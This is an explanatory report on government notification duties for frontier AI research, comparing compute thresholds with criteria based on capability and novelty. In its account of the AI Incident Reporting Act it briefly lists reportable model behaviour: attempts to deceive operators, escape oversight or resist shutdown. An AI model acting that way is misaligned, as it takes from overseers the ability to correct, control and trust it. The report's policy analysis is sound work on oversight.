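# Which AI research should developers have to report to government? Criteria based on innovation and on field of application

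## What a duty to notify AI research consists of

A notification duty is a legal duty to tell an authority about specified work, without having to wait for permission. Makers of new chemicals and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms have had such duties for decades. Since 2023, governments have tried to write them for artificial intelligence. Officials worry that a company could build a system that helps people make biological weapons or break into power grids, and that they would first learn of it when the company announced it.

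Most of these attempts aim at frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI of its time and the work that aims to surpass it. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, unlike a program that only reads X-rays. Developers make one through a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process an enormous amount of text, images or other data for weeks or months. This gradually sets the model's internal numbers, called weights. The total number of arithmetic operations in the run is the model's training compute, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the finished model.

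### One project under five kinds of rule

Suppose a company plans to train a model on virus genomes and sell it to vaccine makers. Under a notification duty, the company sends the authority a description of the plan and may start training immediately. Under a registration rule, it enters its name or its model on a standing list, from which officials can learn who is active in the field but often little about their current work. Under a licensing rule, it may not start training until the authority agrees.

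A company owes an incident report once something has happened, such as the theft of a model's weights. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes incident reporting as reactive, meaning that a specific event triggers it. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a US bill of June 2026, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill also covers dangerous capabilities, even if they have not hurt anyone. A report of such a capability is very close to a notice of a research result.

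Finally, the company's scientists write a paper on which mutations help a virus to spread. Under publication review, a reviewer reads the manuscript before publication and may ask for cuts. This controls what the rest of the world learns, but it doesn't warn officials about work that the company doesn't publish.

### The parts of the duty

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) divides the scope of any rule into what it regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and when it takes effect. A notification duty must specify all four, along with the form to fill in, who receives it and what happens next.

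It is hard to decide who must notify. The European Union's AI Act places its duty on the "provider", roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would instead scale its requirements to the size of the developer. A university group or a cloud company that rents out the chips may fall outside both.

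A company could have to notify government of a research plan, a single experiment, a training run, a finished model or a result. Earlier notice gives officials more time but less information. The vaccine company's plan gives them months of warning, but at that stage the company can only guess what the model will be able to do. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, favours notice of results. It wants developers to share "precursory capabilities", early signs of more dangerous ones, as soon as they identify them and before they deploy the model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes a similar proposal and adds that the rule must define both the exact capabilities and the tests that detect them.

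Developers can be required to report after a particular event or at regular intervals. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which reproduces the AI Act as it stood in July 2026, gives the provider of a sufficiently powerful general-purpose model two weeks from when the model meets the legal condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". Because companies set aside chips well before a large run, the two weeks can start before training does. A 2024 US Commerce Department proposal used regular intervals. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, summarises it as requiring quarterly notices of large training runs and purchases of computing clusters, and a quarterly statement from companies with nothing to report. Because of that statement, a company hiding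 a run would have to lie to the government rather than just stay silent.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest early attempt to say what a report should contain. When it was written, a 2023 order by President Biden required developers to provide "information, reports, or records" without specifying what should be in them. The paper sorts the information by who should see it. Details of current and upcoming training runs, such as the model's design, data and compute, would go only to government. Test results, accidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards would go to government, outside experts, and other developers that also report. Under the paper's appendix on biology, the vaccine company would have to list all biology-related training data, describe any methods it used to strengthen particular biological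 abilities, and name its intended users.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, narrowed the question to what a company could disclose before a frontier run begins. The list includes:

- the expected start and end dates, and the expected compute;
- a description of the training data, including any biological sequences;
- the expected capability level, and whether it approaches a risk threshold;
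- plans for monitoring the model during training;
- the location, owner, energy source and size of the computing cluster, and its security;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

Officials can check several of these items against one another. Researchers have found fairly regular relations between compute, data and performance, so officials would have reason to question a company that declares a huge training run but expects modest capabilities. The notice under Article 52 contains much less information. The provider must send the information that shows its model meets the condition, and officials may learn from it that the model is large but little about what it is for.

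Kolt and colleagues say that the government body that receives the reports should be able to keep secrets, understand the material, act on it, and act impartially. They doubt that one agency will have all these qualities, and suggest that cyber security and biosecurity agencies might each take the reports in their own field.

Under a pure notification duty, a notice may have no further consequences. In the EU, a notified model joins a class "with systemic risk", which carries extra duties, unless the provider persuades the Commission that it is an exception. The Commission can also put a model in that class when it learns of one that nobody notified. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 US senators were considering a stronger measure, a draft that would let the government stop models altogether.

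### Why governments want notice before there is a product

The modest reason for requiring notice is that it gives governments time to prepare. Belfield points out that states used to learn of a powerful new model from a corporate blog post. If they know the date in advance, a government testing institute can reserve staff, a cyber agency can help guard the cluster against spies, and ministries can consider the effects on schools or jobs before the release.

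*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a more drastic reason. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a small cluster can run it afterwards. The weights of the leading open models fit into about one terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies of a model's weights on different machines. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. So if a model is dangerous enough, the last good time to intervene is before it exists. This argument depends on the premise that some models will be catastrophically dangerous or will help to build ones that are. A government that rejects this premise can still accept Belfield's reason.

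A duty to notify that begins at release also misses models while they are used only inside the company, including those that are never released. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate AI research. Outsiders have limited oversight of that use.

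Companies can object that early notice is burdensome and exposes their secrets. Belfield reasonably replies that the burden is small, because a company planning a frontier run already has the information and writing it down costs a small fraction of what the run does. But this argument depends on such runs being few and enormous. If developers had to report individual experiments, filling in the form could take longer than the experiment. Belfield concedes that dates and compute figures could reveal release plans and costs to competitors. He proposes sending the sensitive parts only to the home government, though they could then leak from the government's own computers.

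Kolt and colleagues warn that if developers must disclose the results of safety tests, some may run fewer rigorous tests. Requiring notice of training runs avoids this problem, because a company cannot build a model without training it, though officials would learn more from test results.

### From notice to approval

Advance notice can also be a first step towards requiring approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a path in which companies first tell the government about planned frontier training runs. As risks grow, regulators begin to require a risk assessment before each run, perhaps a "safety case", the structured argument that operators of nuclear power stations must make. Outside assessors could examine it. In time, the regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk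 biological experiments, and a company could train the model only if it showed that the risks were low enough.

Other duties would also become stricter. Disclosures about security could become security standards, reports of large data centres could expand into audits and inspections, and shared test results could lead to a decision on whether the company may release the model. Under Belfield's proposal, a government could enforce these duties by denying advanced chips to companies that refuse to take part. The scheme assumes that AI progress will keep depending on vast amounts of computing power, and Belfield says it would be much less compelling otherwise.

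If the company has to wait before proceeding, the duty is no longer one of notification as defined above. Some people who would accept notification alone will oppose the duty because it could lead to licensing. Their worry is reasonable, since Belfield openly describes that progression. Legislators can explicitly rule out licensing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June executive order, sets up a voluntary framework for government access to advanced models and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted in the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

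### What sets the duty off

The trigger is the test for whether developers must report a piece of work. An innovation criterion is a trigger based on how new or advanced the work is, measured directly or through a proxy such as computing power. For example, a rule could require developers to report any training run that will use more compute than any previous run. A domain criterion is a trigger based on the field or purpose for which the work is meant or can be used. For example, a rule could require developers to report any project that trains a model on virus genomes.

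The vaccine company would have to report under the second rule but not the first, because its model is of ordinary size. The opposite is true of a developer training the largest chatbot in history on text alone. Governments can also combine the two rules, as the US did in its 2023 order, which set a compute threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on genetic sequences than for other models.

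The definition of frontier AI raises the same choice. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) ties the term to capabilities that could cause severe harm, because preventing harm is the reason to regulate. The paper notes the drawback that someone must judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rule applies to it. Its alternative is to cover development that advances the frontier, such as models trained with more compute than any already deployed. A company can check in advance whether a model meets this criterion, but a model trained with more compute is not necessarily more dangerous.

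Any trigger can make two kinds of error. It can miss work that should have been notified, or it can raise a false alarm by catching work when the authority has no use for the notice. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI projects a year, and the authority would want to know about ten of them. A loose trigger catches 400 projects, including all ten, so 390 are false alarms. A strict trigger catches 20, including six of the ten, which leaves four missed cases and 14 false alarms. The loose trigger avoids four missed cases but adds 376 false alarms, so it is better only if a missed case does more than 94 times as much damage as a false alarm.

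For a model that could help to start an epidemic, 94 may seem acceptable, but the calculation makes the loose rule look better than it is because it assumes that officials read the four-hundredth notice as carefully as the first. The Frontier Model Forum warns that overly broad definitions of a reportable incident produce so many reports that they obscure the ones that matter. Its members have an interest in narrow rules because they would have to file those reports, but the point holds for advance notices too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also mentions possible reporting fatigue in its discussion of adverse event reporting.

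The trigger largely determines how useful and how burdensome a notification duty is. Even a well-designed form and a competent agency can do nothing about a project that no one had to report, and each project the trigger adds requires a developer to complete the whole form. Unnecessary notifications are visible because they accumulate at the agency and companies complain about them, while a missed project stays unknown until something goes wrong. An authority that adjusts the trigger in response to complaints will therefore tend to narrow it.

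### Which duties reach research itself

Few existing AI rules require developers to notify government of research. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page states that the AI Act does not cover research, development and prototyping before release. Yet the Act may require notice before training has begun, which seems to conflict with that exemption. Most likely, the duty applies only to companies that plan to market their models, so a laboratory training a very large model purely for science would not have to notify.

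The 2023 US order came closer because it covered "activities related to training, developing, or producing" powerful models, whether or not a product followed. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed turning its reporting requirement into a regular quarterly duty, but AGORA lists that proposal as never finalised. The voluntary framework of June 2026 concerns models close to release and provides for government access for up to 30 days beforehand. Charnock and colleagues point to periodic private reports under new rules in California, New York and the EU. These reports concern existing models, which can include models that a developer uses only internally.

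Some notification duties arise when someone buys a stake in a company. The United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires a buyer to notify the government before taking a large enough stake in a business that works in certain sensitive fields, including AI, and to wait for clearance. Because the purchase triggers this duty, a laboratory can do the same research for years without any notification under the Act if nobody buys such a stake.

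None of these rules requires developers to report a research plan or an experiment as such. Of the rules in force, the EU's applies earliest, when a training run is being planned, and in practice the amount of compute triggers it.

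## Computing power as a measure of how advanced the work is

An innovation criterion needs a measure of how new or advanced a project is, and nearly every government that has tried to write such a criterion has used training compute. Using more compute to train a larger model on more data tends to produce a more capable model, so the largest training run at any time is probably an attempt to go beyond what exists. The inference is indirect, because compute measures how much work the chips did, and a company can use them inefficiently.

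The main attraction of computing power as a measure is that it is known early. Officials cannot test what a model can do until the model exists, but a company knows its compute budget before then. *Recital 112* of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs printed before the Act's articles, relies on this when it states that a provider can know before training ends whether its model will pass a compute threshold.

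A single number also gives a clear rule. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), criticise compute thresholds at length but accept that a law covering only some models needs a clear cutoff, because a qualitative test with several parts would leave developers unsure whether it applied to them. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, in *AI Model Registries* (2024), would have preferred to measure dangerous capabilities directly but judged the tests of the time inadequate. They proposed using compute, model size and the amount of training data until better tests arrive.

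### Estimating the compute of a planned run

A developer can estimate the compute of a run from two design choices. One is the number of parameters, another word for the model's weights. The other is the number of tokens, the fragments of words that make up the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. This gives the usual estimate:

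training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the usual American one is 10^26. The developer would have to notify the European Commission, but could make the training run almost three times larger before reaching the American threshold. These figures are close to those for the largest version of Llama 3, which Meta published in 2024.

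In newer "mixture of experts" models, only a fraction of the parameters are used for any one token, and the formula should include only those active parameters. The formula also leaves out training after the main run, whether on selected examples (fine-tuning) or on tasks where the model's attempts are scored (reinforcement learning). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts both towards the limit, so a company that checked only its main run could exceed the limit months later without noticing.

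### The 2023 order and the Commerce Department's proposal

President Biden's 2023 executive order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that the order treated these figures as temporary. McKernon and colleagues also chose 10^26 for their proposal because it excluded every model deployed before January 2024. No released model had reached the general threshold when the order was issued, so at first it was purely an innovation criterion. A company could cross it only by training a model with more computing power than any on the market.

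The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey in 2024 and published a proposed rule that September. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) lists what companies would have had to report: their development activities, cyber security measures and red-teaming results. Red-teaming means probing a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or helping non-experts build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The bureau based the proposal on its long practice of surveying the defence industry.

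The department never finalised the proposal, which called for quarterly reports. According to McKernon and colleagues, each report would have had to cover the quarter's activities and those projected for the next six months, so a run due to start in May would have appeared in a report filed in January. They thought quarterly reporting would put constant administrative pressure on companies and reveal little more about safety than less frequent updates. They proposed updates twice a year for their own registry. That may suffice for a list of finished models, but it works less well for plans, because a company that decided on a run in February and started it in April could wait until July to report it.

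The US Treasury uses compute to set a notification duty for investors rather than developers. Since January 2025, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe, Americans have had to notify the Treasury of certain investments in Chinese companies whose AI systems took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. The rule prohibits certain deals above 10^25 FLOP, or above 10^24 for systems trained primarily on biological sequences. The notification threshold is a hundredth of the general prohibition threshold, so officials can watch a field develop before they restrict it. But they learn of a laboratory's work only if an American wants to invest in it.

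### The EU's two-week notice

The AI Act uses compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities. Its category of models "with systemic risk" depends on "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because a provider can hardly compare an unfinished model with its rivals' products, Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Under Article 52, the provider must give notice within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will.

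The two-week reporting period can also start when a company changes its plans. Suppose a company plans a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, likes the early results and decides to extend the run by half. The new total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company has two weeks from that decision to report the run.

Providers can argue for an exception when their model is above the computing threshold, and the Commission can designate models below it, so officials can correct both false alarms and missed cases. Missed cases are harder to correct because the Commission has to find a small but dangerous model itself, whereas a provider that wants to escape the extra duties will bring its case to the Commission.

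According to Recital 112, the notice lets the Commission's AI Office anticipate which models are coming to market and lets providers start talking to the office early. The recital treats the notice as especially important for models that a provider plans to release openly, because compliance may be harder to ensure once anyone can download the model.

### The California, New York and Illinois laws

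The three American state laws on frontier AI use almost the same definitions. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on virus genomes would probably not qualify, however large it was. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute.

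A "large frontier developer" is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois adopted the same two thresholds (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, along with models made from these by distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which can transfer much of its ability for a fraction of the compute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version instead follows California's definition, which does not mention distillation. The change made compliance simpler for companies that operate in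 both states, but it removed the only clause aimed at distilled models.

| Rule | Compute line (FLOP) | Further test | What government learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Training activities, security, test results |
| US Treasury investment rule | 10^23 for notice; 10^25 for prohibition, or 10^24 for mainly biological data | Certain investments in Chinese companies | The investment |
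| EU AI Act | 10^25 | General-purpose model | That the model meets the condition, within two weeks |
| California, from 2026 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for the stricter duties | Incidents; summaries of internal-use risks |
| New York, from 2027 | 10^26 | Same revenue test | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years |
| Illinois, from 2027, some duties from 2028 | 10^26 | Same revenue test | Same, plus a yearly disclosure statement and audit reports |

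None of the three laws requires a company to announce a training run. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The provision closest to research reporting requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

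From January 2027, Illinois will bar large frontier developers from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement is a form of registration, as it names the company, its owners, its addresses and its contacts.

The revenue test makes all of this less useful as an early warning. California's legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents, and the test does spare small firms. But investors often pay for frontier training long before customers do. A start-up that has raised billions, sells nothing and trains a model above 10^26 FLOP purely for its own research would owe no quarterly summary, because it has no revenue, and no public report, because it has released nothing. It would have to contact the state only after a serious incident. New York also exempts accredited universities engaged in academic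 research, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), though few universities could afford a training run of this size.

*Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that lawmakers were right to begin with mandatory transparency because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. The duties in these laws mostly fit that reasoning, because companies write their own safety frameworks and the state checks whether they follow them. The threshold does not fit it, because it is a fixed number that legislators took from the 2023 order, and the technology has been moving towards it ever since.

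### Fixed lines and moving ones

In July 2026, only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites analysts' projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and more models are reaching it sooner. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months.

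The first of the two trends causing this problem is rising spending. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a run that only the leading developer could afford soon becomes ordinary.

The second is efficiency. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. If so, a capability that required 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would require about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, less than half of the EU's threshold. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more routine work and misses more of the capabilities it was meant to cover. Raising it would exclude some of the routine work, but even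 more of those capabilities would fall below it.

LawAI, a legal research institute, warned California's policy advisers of this double error and predicted that legislators would leave out any means of updating the threshold unless someone pushed for one. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had similarly feared that a threshold fixed in statute would capture routine development and miss smaller models with worrying capabilities.

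The EU dispute of 2026 is about who should correct the threshold, and when. Article 51 allows the Commission to amend it without a new act of parliament. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to do so and that it had made no commitment, with enforcement due to begin in August. The case for raising the threshold rests on the Act's definition, because if the category is meant for the most advanced models, a threshold that tens of models exceed no longer identifies them. The case against is that companies have planned around 10^25, and that a model that could help someone attack a power grid remains just as dangerous after a rival releases a better one.

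Which side is right depends on the purpose of the notice. An authority should raise the threshold as the frontier moves if it wants to learn about advances, but keep it unchanged or even lower it if it wants to know who holds dangerous capabilities. The Act uses one threshold for both purposes, defining the category by comparison with the frontier and naming it after the risk.

Legislators could instead set a compute threshold that rises automatically. The simplest version, which *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested, covers any model trained with more compute than every model already deployed. This threshold never goes out of date, but companies keep their compute figures secret, so a developer could not tell whether it had exceeded the current record unless the authority published it. The second company to reach a given level would also not have to report. California's legislature acknowledged,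 in a passage that Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn quote, that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk".

McKernon and colleagues offer a more practical version. An authority sets the bar just above the models of the day and keeps revising it. In their example, a developer must register a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
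- at least 10^14 tokens of training data, about six times what the largest Llama 3.1 model used;
- at least 10^12 active parameters;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the model trained primarily on data from a high-risk field or demonstrably makes dangerous work in one easier.

The second condition can cover small models trained on a great deal of text, which companies often build because small models cost less to run. By the formula above, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 10^14 tokens needs 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The model would have to be registered even though it is below both the EU and the American compute thresholds. However, the proposal applies only before public release, so it would have to apply earlier if it were used to require notice of research.

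Someone must also have the power to revise the numbers. One version of SB 1047 set the threshold at 10^26 until 2027 and then gave control of it to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. Legislators moved away from that idea in SB 53. According to the California committee's analysis, they removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer and required the state's technology department to send them yearly recommendations, the first due by January 2027. Legislators must still vote to adopt a recommendation, and any company that a revision would newly cover has a reason to lobby against it.

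### Whether large runs are where innovation happens

Some recent models cast doubt on the assumption made so far that compute tracks how advanced a model is, even if the right threshold changes. *Beyond FLOPs* lists several efficient designs, including Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that performed about as well as standard ones after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, is a harder case for regulators because it was close to the frontier. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), it needed 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model needed 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed no better. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures. If the model has about 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, as published, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the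 EU's threshold. Meta's equally capable model used nearly four times the threshold.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that developers will stop training just short of a threshold and release worse models as a result. That seems unlikely where crossing the threshold only means filling in a form, but it becomes more plausible as a government attaches heavier duties to the same threshold.

A duty to report research raises a further problem, since a new idea may arise long before the large model that uses it. To measure how much compute such ideas take, Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training, that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language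 models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The EU's threshold is 250,000 times higher than that, and the American one is 2.5 million times higher.

Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Several of these were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so testing them didn't require training a whole model, although some tests used many chips for a short time. About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

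Barnett studied whether governments could slow progress by capping compute, and concluded that caps alone probably would not slow it dramatically. The findings also apply to reporting requirements, because an experiment that stays under a strict cap also stays under any higher reporting threshold. However, the study counts only the experiments that researchers chose to publish. It leaves out failed attempts, much of the later work to confirm that an idea works at scale, and everything that closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep to themselves. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount was also growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028.

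Gundlach and colleagues instead studied how much each innovation improved training efficiency, and their findings partly restore the case for compute as a measure. Earlier research had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team took a small transformer, swapped its modern components for older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the tested changes together, including the move to the transformer itself, made a 7.9-fold difference, far less than the earlier estimate.

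Comparing methods at several sizes revealed the missing gains. Let f(C) be the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match the old method's performance at compute C. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error is proportional to C^(−α) under the old method and C^(−β) under the new. Then f(C) is proportional to C^(1−α/β), which is constant if the exponents are equal and rises with compute if β is larger.

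The transformer followed this second pattern when compared with the LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to typical large runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain from the transformer at 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data added a further 3.7-fold. Together with smaller improvements, these gains multiply to 3,360-fold, and the two changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. However, the study extrapolated a long way, from models with at most 29 million parameters, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. It also stops at 2023, before developers began to put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning.

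The transformer appears in both studies, and the two results are compatible. Researchers could invent it on one machine, but it was most valuable to those who could afford enormous training runs. A reporting threshold based on computing power in 2017 would have missed the invention but covered the first very large model built with it. That may be early enough for a government worried mainly about what finished models can do.

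Gundlach and colleagues add that such innovations can look modest in small experiments, so researchers may have to spend heavily before they recognise one. If so, more of the important work would involve large runs that officials could see. However, in their own experiments they detected the transformer's advantage with a series of very small models. A careful laboratory could do the same and stay far below any existing threshold.

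The finding is also less reassuring about models just under the EU's threshold than about much smaller ones. Small laboratories, training models with, say, 10^18 FLOP, have gained relatively little from better methods, but a company training at 5 × 10^24 FLOP works at a scale where the gains are largest. The pattern may also not last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the result but suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up at the time. Barnett similarly expects that researchers short of compute would look for ideas that need less of it. A threshold that brings burdensome duties could lead them to do the same.

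Lowering the computing threshold far enough to catch new methods would not work either. To cover even half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, a government would have to require developers to report projects that fit on a single server with eight H100 chips. Any university group or small company can rent such a server, and nearly all the work they do on it is routine.

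## Direct tests of new capabilities and new methods

A government that finds compute too crude a measure could require developers to report work because it is new. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives an alternative definition of frontier development as work that aims at "novel and broad AI capabilities". Some of the paper's contributors preferred this definition to the one based on danger. Compute is one stand-in for novelty, but a government could also ask developers directly what is new about their projects.

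This kind of test is attractive because a company knows in advance whether it is trying to go beyond existing models, whereas in 2023 nobody had a rigorous way to judge a model's dangers before training. The paper's appendix makes it a basic requirement of rules on development that a developer can work out beforehand whether a planned model falls under them.

The word "aims" makes that possible, but the definition then misses any capability that a company did not set out to create, and it covers many attempts that fail. The word "broad" limits the number of notices, but it also excludes some of the most worrying work. Researchers set a drug-discovery program to look for poisons, and it proposed more than 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons. The definition would exclude that program, however novel, because it was not broad. The paper would leave such systems to more specific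 laws, because their makers intend or at least foresee the harm.

### Three meanings of "new"

"Novel" can refer to what a model does, how researchers trained it, or how much it differs from an earlier version. Each meaning gives a different trigger for reporting.

| Test | What is compared with what | Who judges | When the answer is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capability | The model's abilities with those of earlier models, or with what people can do without it | The developer, from test results | During or after training, sometimes after release |
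| New method | The training technique with those already in use | The researcher, or a specialist authority in doubtful cases | Before the work starts, for whether it is new; often much later, for whether it matters |
| Substantial change | The altered model with its earlier version, or with a model already assessed as safe | Whoever makes the change, under criteria that a regulator sets | Before the change, if the rule counts compute; afterwards, if it measures abilities |

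A project can easily meet one of these tests and fail the others. A laboratory that uses an unusual technique to train an ordinary chatbot has a new method but no new capability. A company that connects last year's model to laboratory instruments may give the model a new capability without any new training. A company that retrains its model at great expense to sound friendlier has changed it substantially, but officials would learn nothing useful from a report of the change.

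### New capabilities

In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in widely used software normally tells its maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it. A 2024 scheme for coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities would extend this practice to AI abilities that can serve both attackers and defenders.

Suppose a developer's testers find that an unreleased model can discover unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations. They send the evidence to a coordinator, a single office in the US government that passes serious reports to the agencies that can act on them. A cybersecurity agency could then work with the developer to find and repair the flaws, perhaps with the help of the same model, before outsiders can use the model. Independent researchers could also send reports to the coordinator.

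The scheme helps less when the capability is already public. If someone improves an open biological design tool until it can help design pathogens, officials cannot delay its release. They can only track how capable such tools are becoming and prepare countermeasures.

Many experts who advised on the scheme thought existing definitions of dual-use capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions can cause both false alarms and missed cases, because a company that fears penalties will report everything, while one that is unsure whether the law protects its report may not report at all.

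The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would create a similar duty by law. Its seven-day deadline would apply to, among other things:

- abilities that could substantially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure;
- abilities that could help people to obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can automate or greatly speed up AI research;
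- a model's attempts to deceive its operators, escape oversight or resist shutdown;
- theft of a model's weights, and some attempts at it;
- near misses, in which only luck prevented one of these from doing serious harm.

The Commerce Department could add to the list by regulation. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records that the bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June.

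A developer would have to report a dangerous ability even in a model it had not released. Deception and similar behaviour are exempt if they appear only because testers set out to provoke them, but cyber and weapons abilities found in a test are not. The words "when unprompted" are harder to explain, because AI systems mostly do research when someone has told them to. A company whose agents run experiments on instruction could therefore argue that it has nothing to report.

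Most of the list does not depend on novelty, so the tenth model that could help with a serious cyberattack would be as reportable as the first. The weapons clause comes closer to a novelty test, because it concerns help for people who "would not otherwise possess such capabilities". If a freely downloadable model already gives them that help, the maker of the next one can argue that its own model adds nothing. *Frontier AI Regulation* favours this kind of comparison, because it considers a capability dangerous only if it makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. This comparison is a sensible way to measure how much danger one model adds, but officials who relied on it could lose track of how many companies had the capability.

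The duty would also apply only to models that the Commerce Department had designated, and the department would have to give particular weight to whether a model had the reportable abilities. Officials would therefore have to suspect a capability before they could require anyone to report it. The bill permits "capability or other thresholds", so the likely solution is to designate models by their compute.

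A company would have to report only what it "knows, or reasonably believes", and the bill does not require it to test anything. The bill could therefore discourage rigorous testing, a worry Kolt and colleagues raise about disclosure duties. It partly addresses this by barring governments from using a report to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it, though they could still act on the danger itself. Failure to report could cost a company up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counted as a separate offence.

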